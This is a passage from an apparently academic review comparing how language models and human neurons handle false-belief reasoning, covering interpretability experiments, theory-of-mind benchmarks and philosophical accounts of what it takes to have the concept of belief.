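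These results support a shared format, but not necessarily a single switch for every context. One reason for caution is that the models had only about three billion parameters, and the same researchers found in their belief paper that models of this size couldn't reliably keep a character's belief apart from reality when the two conflicted. So most of the evidence for sharing comes from models that struggle with the ability the router is supposed to explain.

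The search also rewarded directions that brought the donor's colour into the answer. Some of the transfer between contexts may therefore come from a shared code for colours, like the value slot, rather than a shared router. The researchers checked for this by using donors with a different colour, and the model usually gave the colour from its own text. But they report this check for paintings and reality in Qwen, not for transfer between other contexts such as hypotheticals and beliefs.

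The results also depended heavily on the choice of directions. In Qwen, a direction calculated from the average difference between the two kinds of hidden state changed 58% of answers, the same share as a random direction, while four learned directions changed all of them. The objection about unused directions is therefore more serious here.

Other experiments in the same paper found separate routers. In larger models, the router for "Alice believes" had no effect on "Alice used to believe", and vice versa, although both used the same value slot. Paintings of photographs and photographs of paintings also had their own routers. Steele and colleagues say it is still unknown whether the routers for two simple contexts, such as a belief and a painting, would separate in the same way.

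Changing what a model reports doesn't always change what it infers. The researchers gave Qwen a rule that blue and green objects go to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. Directions that changed the reported colour every time never changed who got the object. Other directions changed who got it every time but changed the reported colour in only 32% of cases. In Falcon3, however, directions for the colour also changed the recipient about half the time. The results suggest that controlling a model's report of what Anna thinks might not change its predictions about what she will do, although the test didn't involve beliefs.

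### Attention heads for reports of belief and reality

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, ablated attention heads, rather than swapping internal states, to look for heads that separate belief from reality. Mechanist is an AI system that forms hypotheses and runs experiments on other models, so an independent team should check its results with particular care.

The system asked models three kinds of question about facts that they had probably learned in training:

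| Name in the study | What the model reads | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | A question about where the 2026 World Cup final is held | New Jersey |
| Personal belief | James believes it is in Los Angeles. Where is it in reality? | New Jersey |
| Attributed belief | James believes it is in Los Angeles. Where does James think it is? | Los Angeles |

The name "personal belief" is confusing because the question tests whether the model still gives the factual answer after a passage about James's mistake, not whether it represents a belief of its own.

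The system estimated how strongly each head's weights affected the right answer, excluded heads that were important for world knowledge, and switched off the best candidates. In Pythia-1B, switching off a single head in layer 4 cut accuracy on what James thinks from 86% to 34%. Switching off three other heads cut accuracy on the facts from 78% to 21%, while accuracy on what James thinks rose to 100%. General language performance barely changed, and switching off random heads had little effect.

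These effects are much larger than those from the belief localizers, perhaps partly because Mechanist chose heads for their influence on the answer. But the heads may not be specific to beliefs. The model was choosing between two answers, so scores of 34% and 21% mean that it usually gave the wrong one. Without the three heads, it always gave James's answer when asked what he thinks, and still gave it about 79% of the time when asked about the facts. A simpler explanation is that the head in layer 4 helps the model copy an answer from the text, while the other three help it resist copying and use what it learned in training.

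Mechanist could have tested this by replacing James with an old brochure that lists the wrong city. If the same heads controlled what the model said about the brochure, they would not be specific to beliefs. Wang and colleagues don't report such a test.

They do report similar heads in OLMo and Qwen models. One head was often enough for a model to answer what James thinks, but giving the correct fact despite his mistake depended on more heads in the larger models, including 25 in Pythia-2.8B. Mechanist also strengthened the relevant heads depending on the type of question. This raised accuracy on new facts by 15.3 percentage points in the smallest Pythia model, 8.8 in the middle one and 3.5 in the largest. Adding an instruction to the prompt raised it by at most 3.1 points. Heads that control how much a model relies on the text would produce the same improvement.

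### How this compares with the human neurons

In the human recordings, a decoder that separated false beliefs from true ones did no better than chance on photographs. In language models, directions that control answers in one kind of context also control them in others, including paintings. The two tests measure different things, so these results don't by themselves show a clear difference between brains and models.

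| | Human neurons | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| What the researchers trained | A decoder that tells false beliefs from true ones | Directions that change the colour a model reports |
| Where they applied it without retraining | Stories about false and true photographs | Other contexts, such as paintings, hypotheticals and the past |
| What they did | Predicted the type of story from the cells' firing | Changed the hidden state and observed the answer |
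| Result | 50%, which is chance | 71–89% average transfer |

Both tests check whether something that works for one kind of representation also works for another. But the human decoder detects whether a belief is false, while the model's slot and router produce the content of the belief. A model with a slot and a router can answer a question about Anna's belief by fetching "blue" and one about reality by fetching "red", without having to compare the two colours or represent that Anna is wrong. The results from both humans and models would be consistent with a brain that uses a shared slot and router for beliefs and photographs but also has a separate signal for false beliefs.

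A painting is also a poor match for the photographs in the human study, because those were accurate at first and a painting of a green cup may never have matched the real one. A closer comparison would train a classifier on a model's hidden states for false-belief and true-belief stories, then apply it to stories about false and true photographs. No published study seems to have done this, although it would be much easier than recording from patients.

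The model results do suggest a test for people. If the brain has something like a value slot, a decoder trained to recognise "table" when it is Tom's belief should also work when the table is where the jar really is. Jamali and colleagues asked patients where Tom believed the jar was and where they thought it was, so their recordings might allow a rough version of this test. As before, though, the decoder might detect only the word that patients were about to say.

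If the brain has something like a router, some cells should signal whether a question is about Tom's belief or the facts, regardless of the answer. The 42 cells that responded differently to questions about beliefs and questions about physical records are a possible example, but those questions also differed in wording. Imaging by Kolling and colleagues found medial frontal activity that changed with whose evidence people needed to use, which would also fit a router. Neither study tested storing an answer separately from selecting it.

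The decisive test would be to intervene in the brain as was done in the models. If a patient's brain has a router, stimulating it should change the patient's answer about Tom from "the table" to "the cupboard", without making the patient name a place that isn't in the story. As of October 2026, no human study seems to have tested for a slot or a router.

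## How models answer false-belief stories, and altered ones

A unit can help a model reason about beliefs only if the model can reason about beliefs. The models in the 2023 preprint got only about half of the false-belief questions right. Newer models do much better, but they could be using shortcuts. Someone who has the concept of belief can apply it when a familiar story takes an unusual turn, when they have to act on what someone else thinks, and when they might be wrong themselves. Researchers have tested models in all three situations.

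### The transparent bag

The debate began in 2023, when the psychologist Michal Kosinski claimed that theory of mind may have emerged in language models without anyone intending it. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote 40 new false-belief tasks, so that models couldn't have memorised the answers. GPT-4 solved 75% of them, about as many as six-year-olds do, according to *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025). Kosinski concluded that either the models had developed theory of mind or the tests don't measure it in people.

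Tomer Ullman responded by altering the stories slightly. In the story about Sam and a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", he made the bag transparent, so Sam can see the popcorn and has no false belief. GPT-3.5 still predicted that she would think the bag contained chocolate.

The shortcut explanation is that the model had learned how such stories usually end. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that classic false-belief tests and their answers are widely available online, so they are probably in most models' training data. New stories with the same plot don't rule out this explanation, because the rule "answer with what the label says" works for any mislabelled container.

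But the error might have little to do with beliefs. Keller and Eisenmann raise the objection that language models have never seen a transparent bag. Hu and colleagues point out that a model might fail because it doesn't connect transparency with what Sam can see. They also cite an experiment in which people did worse on the altered stories too, though not as badly as the models. One could ask the model whether Sam can see the popcorn. If it answered yes but still gave "chocolate" as her belief, the problem would lie in inferring her belief from what she sees.

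Ullman's examples have been public since 2023, so newer models may have trained on them. For *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn therefore wrote a new story for each of his principles. They gave the stories to reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Claude, which companies train to work through a problem in writing before answering. These models did better when the story or prompt was altered.

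De Haan and colleagues think reasoning makes models more reliable at finding the right answer but doesn't give them a new kind of theory of mind. This is plausible, but their evidence is indirect. Claude was the only model whose reasoning they could switch off completely, and they describe their comparisons as imperfectly controlled. Whether or not they are right, the transparent-bag story is no longer good evidence about the best models.

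### Forty-one models and David's wine

In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott and colleagues tested 41 open-weight models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen 2.5 families. In one false-belief story, David puts wine in the garage and goes out for snacks. While he is out, Marta moves the wine to the fridge. David comes back to get the wine, and the model has to complete "David thinks the wine is in the". In the true-belief version, David is there when Marta moves the wine.

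There were 12 such stories in 16 versions each, or 192 passages. The versions varied whether David saw the move, whether the last sentence used "thinks" or "looks for", which place the story mentioned first, and which it mentioned last. Each passage mentioned each place twice, so a model couldn't succeed by picking the more frequent one.

For each passage, the researchers calculated

log odds = log P(garage) − log P(fridge).

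Positive log odds count as the answer "garage", and negative log odds as "fridge". A model was classed as sensitive to what David knows if its log odds were reliably higher when he had missed the move. A sensitive model can still answer badly. For example, if its log odds are −1 when David misses the move and −3 when he sees it, it answers "fridge" both times and gets only half of the passages right.

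Fourteen of the 41 models were sensitive. Average accuracy was 56.4%, and the best models, versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters, scored 74.5%. The 613 people tested, who each read one passage, got 82.7% right. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size, although the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 beat the one with 32 billion. In a separate test of seven larger models, all were sensitive, but the best scored only 73.4%.

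The researchers also tested whether patterns in language could explain how people answer. If they could, knowing whether David saw the move would not improve predictions of people's answers that already used a model's log odds for each passage. For all 41 models, this information improved the predictions substantially. The log odds of the best single model accounted for 26% of the variation in people's answers from passage to passage.

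Trott and colleagues conclude that people may rely on something besides language statistics. But their result only covers what these models learned from text, and text may contain more than they learned. If a stronger model got every passage right, its log odds would closely follow whether David saw the move, so that fact would add little beyond the log odds. However, the strongest models have had a lot of training besides predicting text, so their success wouldn't show that language statistics are enough either.

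### What "thinks" suggests

People and models were both more likely to answer "garage" when the sentence said "David thinks" than when it said "David looks for", whether or not David had seen the move. "Thinks" often suggests that someone is wrong, since we would normally say "David knows" if he were right. The bias in people was close to the middle of the range for models, so it could come from language statistics.

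A model that always answered "garage" after "thinks" and "fridge" after "looks for" would get exactly half of the passages right while ignoring what David saw. The best models do better than that, but Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, found that these models still rely on the verb. They gave the same passages to copies of OLMo 2 and Pythia models saved at different points in training. At the end of the main stage of training, the OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters were above chance on false-belief passages that said "thinks", but below chance on those that said "looks for". Late in this stage, the 13-billion-parameter model suddenly got worse at true-belief passages with "thinks", which a model can answer correctly by saying where the wine is. Further training on instructions and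 preferred answers then clearly improved this model's answers to false-belief passages with "looks for".

The Pythia models, which had trained on about a tenth as much text, stayed at chance at every size. The smallest OLMo 2 model also stayed at chance, despite training on much more text. The models generally learned to answer factual questions, such as who moved the wine, before questions about beliefs.

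The most worrying result came from asking about Marta, who moved the wine and so always knows it is in the fridge. The OLMo 2 model with 13 billion parameters gave "garage" a higher probability for Marta when David had missed the move than when he had not.

This suggests that a unit selective for false-belief stories might encode that somebody in the story is mistaken without encoding who. To test this, researchers could end the same stories with a question about Marta. If the unit still distinguished the two versions, it wouldn't be tracking the belief of the person in the question.

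### Echoing the last colour

Before looking for the mechanism, Steele and colleagues checked which models could reliably answer questions about the stories in which Carol sees only one of two people paint a cup.

A model could just repeat the last colour it read, so the researchers randomised who painted first. They then calculated the order gap:

order gap = accuracy when the painter Carol saw went last − accuracy when that painter went first.

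A model that always repeats the last colour gets 100% in the first case and 0% in the second. Its overall accuracy is about 50%, and its order gap is 100 percentage points. A model that bases its answers on what Carol saw should have a gap close to zero.

Three models with about three billion parameters failed in different ways. Pythia mostly repeated the last colour, and Falcon3 was unreliable. Qwen2.5 was right 87% of the time overall, but its accuracy differed by 28 points depending on which painter went first. If the two orders were equally common, it was right nearly every time when the painter Carol saw went last, but only about 73% of the time when that painter went first.

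Three models from different families, each with about seven billion parameters, answered well in either order. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 made no mistakes, but each answered only 60 stories, so their true error rates could be as high as about 5%.

The jump in performance between three and seven billion parameters partly reflects how the researchers posed the questions. After four worked examples, the small Qwen model reached 87% regardless of order. But when a stated belief conflicted with a stated fact, the examples didn't help, and the model learned a strategy from them that depended on the order of the sentences.

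Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 88% of questions about what one character thinks another believes about an object's colour. When the stories were about an object that someone had moved, its accuracy fell to between 57% and 65%, with an order gap of 60 to 70 points. The gap shows that the model was mostly going by position, though the accuracy alone could be mistaken for partial understanding.

The easier the story, the smaller the model that can answer it correctly. Just before the question, Steele and colleagues state who saw what. David's story instead requires the model to use the earlier detail that he was out when Marta moved the wine, and some models of similar size did much worse on it. So these models begin to answer one simple kind of story correctly at seven billion parameters, but there's no reason to think a general ability to reason about beliefs appears at that size.

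### Recent models, and acting on beliefs

The strongest models now do too well on the simple tests for those tests to distinguish between them. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) reports that models get near-perfect scores on several older story collections just by writing out their reasoning first.

When people know where an object is, this knowledge tends to influence their predictions about someone who doesn't, a bias called the curse of knowledge. GPT-5 didn't show this bias in a test described in a paper in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In the test, an object ends up in a red container, but a character should still believe it is in a blue one. GPT-5 gave the blue container a probability of about 100% and the red one 0%, however much reasoning the researchers allowed. GPT-4o sometimes chose whichever container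 now stood where the blue one had been. The paper counts this as an error, although a person might also go back to the same spot.

Because people act on their beliefs, some researchers ask models to choose actions. Lombardi and Lenci (2025), in *Doing Things with Words*, put GPT-4o-mini in simulated situations where, for example, someone asks "Can you open the window?" and the handle is broken. The best response depends on who knows about the handle. The model often chose actions that didn't fit the characters' beliefs, but it was small and fairly weak even for its time.

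*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tested whether models could plan actions that would give other characters particular true or false beliefs, without persuading them verbally. GPT-5 completed about 80% of the tasks, more than the human participants did, but the context affected its performance more than theirs. Failing a question about a character's belief predicted failing the matching planning task for some models but not for GPT-5, so answering questions about beliefs isn't always a simpler version of acting on them.

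*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested models and people with games instead of stories. In one game, the player was an employee choosing whether to work or shirk, while an employer chose whether to inspect. The employer was a program that adapted to the player over 150 rounds. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did. GPT-4.1 matched them only when the researchers had it predict the employer's choice before each move, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and a DeepSeek model earned less than people even with this step. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 adapted to opponents of different sophistication better than people did.

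The games are good evidence that GPT-5 can use an opponent's past behaviour strategically. They are weaker evidence that it reasons about the opponent's beliefs, because a player can do well by predicting moves without thinking of the opponent as believing anything.

### Knowing what others know, and what you don't

Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, devised a game that tests both acting on beliefs and recognising one's own ignorance. The model is a player in a room where people come and go and move objects between containers. At the end of each round, it learns who will have to say what is in one of the containers. A correct answer gives that person's team a point. Before the answer, the model can tell someone what is in the container, ask someone what is in it, or pass. Telling or asking deducts half a point, and passing deducts nothing.

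If your teammate B will have to answer, you should tell B if someone changed what was in the box while B was out, and pass if B already has the right answer in mind. If you will have to answer and you left the room while the others stayed, you should ask B, because something may have changed since you left.

Ackerman tested ten people and 28 models released since May 2024. When models had to choose without first reasoning in writing, those older than GPT-5 did no better than chance on any part of the game. More recent models matched people in dealing with what others knew, but none did much better than chance in dealing with what they themselves knew.

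He then gave some of the more capable models two easier versions. In one, they answered questions about the same scenes, such as what B believed was in the box. In the other, they chose an action after reading a list of what each player knew or believed.

| What the model had to take into account | Choosing an action | Answering a question | Choosing an action with the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a teammate knows what is in the container | 89% | 95% | 98% |
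| A teammate's true or false belief about it | 64% | 99.7% | 97% |
| Whether the player knows what is in the container | 53% | 62% | 92% |

The second row suggests that ordinary false-belief tests can overstate what models can do. The models could almost always say what a mistaken teammate believed, but most of them often chose the wrong action when they had to use this kind of information. Models that answered without reasoning tended to tell a teammate what was in the container even when the teammate's belief was already correct. GPT-5.2 was an exception, choosing the correct action 98% of the time.

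The models had trouble with their own knowledge both in the game and when Ackerman asked them directly whether they knew for certain what was in the container. On the part of the game that tested this, five of the seven models scored exactly 50%, the score a model would get by always making the same choice. When models could reason in writing, the best ones were close to perfect on every part of the game, including this one.

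It's less clear that the difference is between self and other. When a teammate has a false belief, the text describes the change the teammate missed. When the player's knowledge may be out of date, the text can't describe what happened after the player left, so the model has to consider a change that nobody mentions. Models may struggle to think about unmentioned events, whoever missed them. A fairer comparison would have the player and B leave together and ask whether B knows for certain what is in the box. If models did as badly on that question, their problem wouldn't be specific to reasoning about themselves.

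The player called "you" is also a role in a game, so the results are only weak evidence of whether a model can recognise gaps in what it learned during training. And failing this part of the game doesn't show that a model lacks the concept of belief. Ackerman cites research in which only children over five showed a similar understanding of their own ignorance, and most children pass false-belief tests before that age.

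Other results suggest that the better models were tracking what people knew. Among models that answered immediately, adding irrelevant events to a scene made no consistent difference, but adding events that changed what someone knew or believed lowered the accuracy of those that had been doing well. A model that merely matched the scene to familiar stories would be less likely to show this pattern. The scenes also seem to be unfamiliar, since Ackerman found few or none of the game's distinctive phrases in four large public collections of training text.

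### Matching answers or matching computations

Hu and colleagues argue that researchers disagree about theory of mind in language models partly because some ask whether a model gives the same answers as people, while others ask whether it reaches them by the same computation. Claims that models have theory of mind mostly rest on matching answers, and critics use altered stories to argue that the computation is different, so both sides can be right.

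They compare this with a test of self-recognition in which an animal or child with a red dot on its forehead looks in a mirror. Touching the dot is supposed to show that it recognises itself. An engineer could build a robot that raises its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass, but this wouldn't show that it recognises itself, or that children pass in the same way.

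Testing more behaviour has limited value. A program that looks up products in a table can add an entry each time it gets a multiplication wrong, and so make fewer mistakes without learning to multiply. Hu and colleagues raise a similar worry about "training away", their term for companies updating models on the stories that exposed the models' failures. They recommend testing models that anyone can download, because those stay the same after a test becomes public.

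Hu and colleagues would rather test whether models use the same computation as people, but nobody knows for sure what computation people use. People may work backwards from what someone does, using a theory of how beliefs and desires lead to actions. They may instead imagine themselves in the other person's place, or go straight from visible cues to a judgement. Hu and colleagues mention all three possibilities, and a model that matched one of them might still not match people.

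Two systems that work in the same way should tend to make mistakes on the same stories, so the most accurate model isn't necessarily the most human. GPT-5 avoids the curse of knowledge, which affects people, while the much weaker models in the 41-model study shared people's bias about "thinks". For a comparison with human neurons, a model that does poorly on the stories the patients found hard may be more informative than one that gets everything right.

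## What it takes to have the concept of belief

Suppose researchers found units that distinguished false beliefs from true ones in every story they tried, and showed that a model's answers depended on those units. Someone might then argue that the model has the concept of belief, in four steps:

1. Some units vary with whether the belief that a system ascribes to someone is true or false.
2. The system uses this difference when it answers or acts.
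3. A system that uses such a signal represents beliefs as beliefs.
4. So it has the concept of belief.

The words "as beliefs" matter because a system can respond to something without representing it as what it is. A smoke alarm, for example, responds to fires but doesn't represent them as fires. The 2023 preprint doesn't spell out these steps, but its argument from selective dimensions to an ability to represent another's perspective needs something like them. Hu and colleagues are more cautious, and describe the preprint's results as potentially suggestive evidence that models develop representations relevant to theory of mind.

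### Different signals for different premises

The evidence for premise 1 is good for the human cells and for the hidden states of language models as a whole, but weaker for single dimensions of those states. However, the activity may instead track something that only accompanies false beliefs in the stories tested, such as a disagreement between Tom and the patient.

Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to read from a language model's hidden states whether a statement was true, using only statements without negation, such as "Paris is the capital of France". In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) describe their own earlier test, which added statements like "Paris is not the capital of France". Accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had received some training on other negated statements. The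 probes had found something that correlated with truth only in the kind of statement Azaria and Mitchell used.

Someone defending the argument can accept all this, because premise 1 allows the units to vary with other things too. But premise 3 is then harder to defend, because the signal it treats as a representation of belief might mean several things.

Premise 2 has some support in both brains and models. In the patients, decoding was better when they answered correctly, although nobody has silenced the cells to see whether the answers change. In models, researchers have changed the answers by changing internal states. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that a language model could use information about beliefs even if it is trained only to predict the next word, because what a system was trained to do is different from how it does it. Evolution favoured people who left more descendants, and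 people still keep track of what is true, at least about some things. Similarly, a model could learn to track what Tom believes because this improves its predictions.

A more serious problem is that the evidence for the two premises mostly concerns different states. The dimensions in the 2023 preprint vary with whether a belief is true, but nobody has tested whether models use them. Models do use the routers that select between a belief and reality, but a router doesn't indicate whether the belief is true. The argument requires a single signal that varies with whether a belief is true and that the model uses. The best candidate is the set of hidden states in Llama-3-70B that encode whether a character saw a change, since copying them switched the model's answer. In those stories, missing the change makes the character's belief false, so these states satisfy both premises. But they could just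 as naturally be described as representing who saw what.

Herrmann and Levinstein also discuss a condition that Harding (2023) proposed for representations of grammar in language models, which requires that the activity can be wrong. If a patient's cells indicated a true belief during a false-belief story and the patient then answered "the cupboard", the cells would have misrepresented Tom's belief. The recordings don't clearly show this, since decoding accuracy on trials with wrong answers didn't fall below chance.

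### A ledger with a perfect false-belief unit

To test premise 3, imagine a simple program that keeps a ledger about Tom:

| Object | Where Tom last saw it | Where it is | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jar | Table | Cupboard | Yes |
| Cup | Shelf | Shelf | No |

When an object moves, the program updates the object's location. It updates the place where Tom last saw the object only if he is watching. It then compares the two places and fills in the last column. If you ask where Tom thinks an object is, the program checks for a mismatch. If there is one, it gives the place where Tom last saw the object. Otherwise, it gives the object's real location.

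The mismatch column is a perfect false-belief unit. It reads "yes" when you move the jar behind Tom's back, and "no" when you only open the jar or when Tom watches the move through the window. It doesn't respond to photographs, because the ledger has no entries for them. The program also uses the column. If you set every entry in it to "no", the program answers "the cupboard" in the false-belief story but still gets the true-belief stories right. If you copy "shelf" from another run into the entry for where Tom last saw the jar, the program answers "the shelf". So the ledger passes tests of selectivity, ablation and state swapping more cleanly than any brain or language model has.

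Hardly anyone would say that the ledger has the concept of belief. It represents only what Tom last saw. In the standard stories, this coincides with what he believes, but he can also form beliefs without seeing anything. If you phone him to say that you've moved the jar, the ledger still shows him believing it is on the table. If he knows that you always tidy up at night, he may expect to find the jar in the cupboard even though he last saw it on the table.

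The ledger's entries about Tom also can't be used to predict what he will do. They don't imply that he will walk to the table, because the ledger doesn't record whether he wants the jar.

The program also doesn't allow for the possibility that its own record is false. Suppose someone puts the jar back on the table, but the program's record isn't updated and still places it in the cupboard. Tom is now right and the record is wrong, but the program still counts the mismatch as Tom's mistake. A person in the same position could recognize that either they or Tom must be wrong, without knowing which.

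Premise 3 therefore looks false, but functionalists have a good reply. They hold that a mental state is defined by what causes it and what it causes, whatever it is made of. A functionalist can agree that this ledger lacks the concept and recommend adding the missing connections. The program could update Tom's entries when he hears something, works something out or forgets. It could record what he wants and predict what he will do. It could have entries for other people and for beliefs on any subject, including beliefs about beliefs. It could also have entries for its own record, marked as possibly mistaken. On this view, a ledger with enough of these connections would have the concept, and objecting that it is still only entries in a table would be like objecting that a brain is only cells firing.

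This reasoning doesn't commit a functionalist to granting the concept of belief to an enormous list of questions with stored answers, because the answers don't depend on one another. If someone changed the answer about what Tom saw, the answer about what he will do would stay the same unless they changed that too.

The reply is persuasive, but the original argument still fails. The reason to credit the richer ledger with the concept is its connections, and the mismatch column adds almost nothing. You could delete that column and have the program compare the two places when needed. A false-belief unit is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for having the concept of belief.

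### Ascribing any belief to anyone

Philosophers disagree about which connections matter, partly because they disagree about what a concept is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three main views, which treat concepts as mental representations, abilities, or abstract objects such as the meanings of words. If the concept of belief is a particular representation in the head, researchers might be able to find it. If it is an ability, they could find what makes the ability possible, but there needn't be a single thing that is the concept.

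Many theorists accept the generality constraint, a requirement Gareth Evans proposed in 1982. If you can think that Tom is hungry and that the dog is asleep, you must also be able to think that the dog is hungry and that Tom is asleep. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes this as free recombinability, the ability to combine a concept with any of your other suitable concepts.

You can vary the thought that Tom believes the jar is on the table by replacing Tom with Mary or yourself, the table with any other place, or believing with hoping. With four people and five places, there are 4 × 5 = 20 beliefs about where the jar is. There are 4 × 20 = 80 beliefs about those beliefs, such as Mary's belief that Tom thinks it is on the table, and 320 at the next level. Someone with the concept of belief should be able to think any of these until there are too many levels to follow. The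 original ledger can represent only five because it covers only Tom.

It is doubtful that the ledger even represents Tom. Textor explains in *The Semantic Challenge to Russell's Principle* that, for Evans, knowing which thing you are thinking about is what enables you to have an indefinite variety of thoughts about it. The ledger can't represent that Tom is tall or that he arrived late, because "Tom" appears in it only as part of a column heading.

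Philosophers disagree about how strictly to apply the constraint. *The generality of particular thought* raises objections to two arguments for a strong version and defends a weaker one. So someone who can't combine a concept with a few others may still have the concept.

Adults satisfy the constraint for belief about as well as anyone could. Young children are harder to judge, because the constraint concerns which thoughts they can have, whether or not those thoughts are correct. A three-year-old who says that Cookie Monster thinks the cookies are where they really are may have had a mistaken thought about what Cookie Monster thinks.

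Similarly, a language model can write a sentence ascribing almost any belief to almost anyone, but this doesn't show that it has the corresponding thought. Experiments on the models' internals are better evidence. The directions that controlled the answers also worked for new combinations of names, objects and colours, which suggests that the models have reusable parts. But the models that Prakash and colleagues studied couldn't keep track of who had seen whom among three characters.

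Results on beliefs about beliefs are also mixed. Hu and colleagues cite one study in which GPT-4 did better than people on questions with six levels of mental states, and another in which models did worse with each added level. People also lose track eventually, so this decline doesn't show that models lack the concept of belief.

### Peacocke's two conditions

Christopher Peacocke's *A Study of Concepts* (1992) explains each concept by what a thinker must do to have it. His simplest example is "and". To have this concept, a thinker must find it primitively compelling to infer "the jar is full" from "the jar is full and the lid is on", and to infer the combined claim from the two separate ones. Ludwig (1994), in *Blueprint for a Science of Mind*, explains that this means finding the steps compelling without having inferred them from anything else, and without needing anything else to justify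 them. He adds that Peacocke tries to derive Evans's generality constraint from this approach, which would mean that the two accounts support each other.

For belief, Peacocke gives one condition about oneself and one about other people. Speaks (2004), in *Peacocke on self-knowledge, consciousness, and concept-possession*, puts them in a simplified form:

- When you consciously judge that the jar is in the cupboard, you find it primitively compelling that you believe it is there, and you do so because you have made that judgement.
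- When you judge that Tom believes the jar is on the table, you commit yourself to his being in a state that explains what he thinks and does in the same way as that belief would explain what you think and do.

Adults meet both conditions without effort. You don't need to observe your own behaviour to know that you believe the jar is in the cupboard. The children who said they had always expected a pencil in the candy box might meet the condition about oneself, since it concerns what they judge now, and they would probably agree that they think there is a pencil inside. It is less clear whether they meet the condition about other people, because they make the same mistake about what another child will think.

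The condition about oneself is hard to apply to language models because it involves conscious judgement. If models judge nothing consciously, they have no opportunity to meet it, and whether they have the concept of belief depends on whether they are conscious. Speaks points out that he can say he knows his name is Jeff Speaks without first consciously judging that it is, which might justify relaxing the condition. If people can ascribe some beliefs to themselves this way, perhaps it is enough that taking something to be true leads directly to thinking that one believes it.

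Researchers could test that version by changing the hidden states that make a model treat the jar as being in the cupboard, then checking whether its answer to "Do you believe the jar is in the cupboard?" changes along with its answer to "Where is the jar?" A model that had only learned to put "I believe" in front of its answers might pass, so they would also have to check whether it treats its own belief as the same kind of state as Tom's. For example, if the model is told that it and Tom relied on the same misleading sign, it should conclude that both of them may be wrong.

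### Perception, desire and action

Peacocke's account of "and" is one version of the broader idea that having a concept means being ready to draw certain inferences with it. For belief, the important inferences involve perception, desire and action. If Tom watched the jar go into the cupboard, he probably believes it is there. If he believes the jar is on the table and wants it, he will go to the table. And if he believes it is on the table when it is in the cupboard, he is mistaken.

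Most adults draw these inferences all the time. Young children seem to be able to draw some of them before others. In one of Zaitchik-Samet's experiments, three-year-olds, who usually fail the standard false-belief task, could reason from a lie to a false belief.

Language models have also done better with some of the links than with others. Hu and colleagues describe two studies from 2023. In one, Gandhi and colleagues tested inferences between what characters see, believe and do, and found that GPT-4's answers followed human patterns. In the other, Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4 and PaLM 2 could track characters' beliefs but struggled to turn them into actions. More recent models showed a similar gap in Ackerman's game, but the best ones closed it when they could reason in writing first. By this standard, today's best models have much more of the concept than those in the 2023 preprint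 had.

It is less clear how many of the inferences someone needs. Fodor (2004), in *Having Concepts*, argues that there is no good answer. If you need all of them, then two people who disagree about anything to do with beliefs have different concepts of belief, and nobody shares the concept. If you need only some, there must be a principled way to choose them. Fodor thinks this would require separating inferences that hold because of what "belief" means from those that merely happen to be right, and he thinks nobody has explained how to do that.

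The usual definition of the concept of belief mentions falsity, other believers and action, but someone could reasonably ask why it leaves out the link between seeing and believing. Two researchers who disagree about whether that link is required could agree about every inference a model draws and still disagree about whether it has the concept. One solution is to treat having the concept as a matter of degree. Fodor rejects this because he thinks that similarity between concepts can't replace their being the same. For comparing people with models, though, saying which inferences each of them draws is more informative than saying only whether they have the concept.

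### Thinking about beliefs as such

Fodor holds that having the concept of a dog is simply being able to think about dogs as dogs. Being able to sort dogs from other things isn't enough, because if dogs are the only things that bark, someone who has only the concept of a thing that barks can sort them perfectly by their barking.

Testing more cases doesn't always help. Every possible triangle is also a closed figure with three straight sides, so no example could show which of the two concepts someone was using to sort shapes. Fodor concludes that sorting shows you have a concept only if you use that concept to sort, which requires already having it. He similarly argues that someone who recognises pain by how people behave may have only the concept of the behaviour. The ledger likewise sorts false beliefs from true ones by what Tom last saw, which shows at most that it represents what he last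 saw.

In another example, Fodor imagines a bluebird that flies at night and has a distinctive song. You could learn to recognise this bird by its song without being able to recognise blue things in the dark or night-flying birds in general. For Fodor, this shows that concepts can't be abilities to recognise things, because the ability to recognise a combination doesn't come from the ability to recognise its parts. A false belief is also a combination, so a unit could respond to false beliefs through a cue for the whole situation, such as someone missing a change, even if nothing in the system stands for "false" or "belief".

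Fodor also rejects the idea that having one concept requires having others, as Stainton and Viger (2000) explain in discussing an earlier book of his. On this view, a creature could think about beliefs with no concept of desire or perception. The ledger would lack the concept of belief because nothing in it is a thought about belief, not because it has no column for what Tom wants.

On Fodor's account, people clearly have the concept because they can think about beliefs as such, so the 2021 recordings hardly matter to the question. The account gives researchers less guidance about models. Fodor suggests that sorting by a criterion involves having a representation of it that plays the right kind of causal role. State swaps can show that an internal state has a causal role, but not that it represents belief. They can still rule out some alternatives. Because stated and inferred beliefs share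 a value slot, the slot can't hold only what a character saw. But the slot also holds facts, so it doesn't represent anything as a belief.

McGinn objects in *Fodor on Concept Possession* that even Fodor makes concepts sound too much like abilities. Concepts may instead be what gives us the ability to think, much as eyes are the structures we see with and not acts of seeing. Someone can have a concept without feeling like using it. If McGinn is right, a model that answers badly until it writes out its reasoning might have had the concept of belief before it did so.

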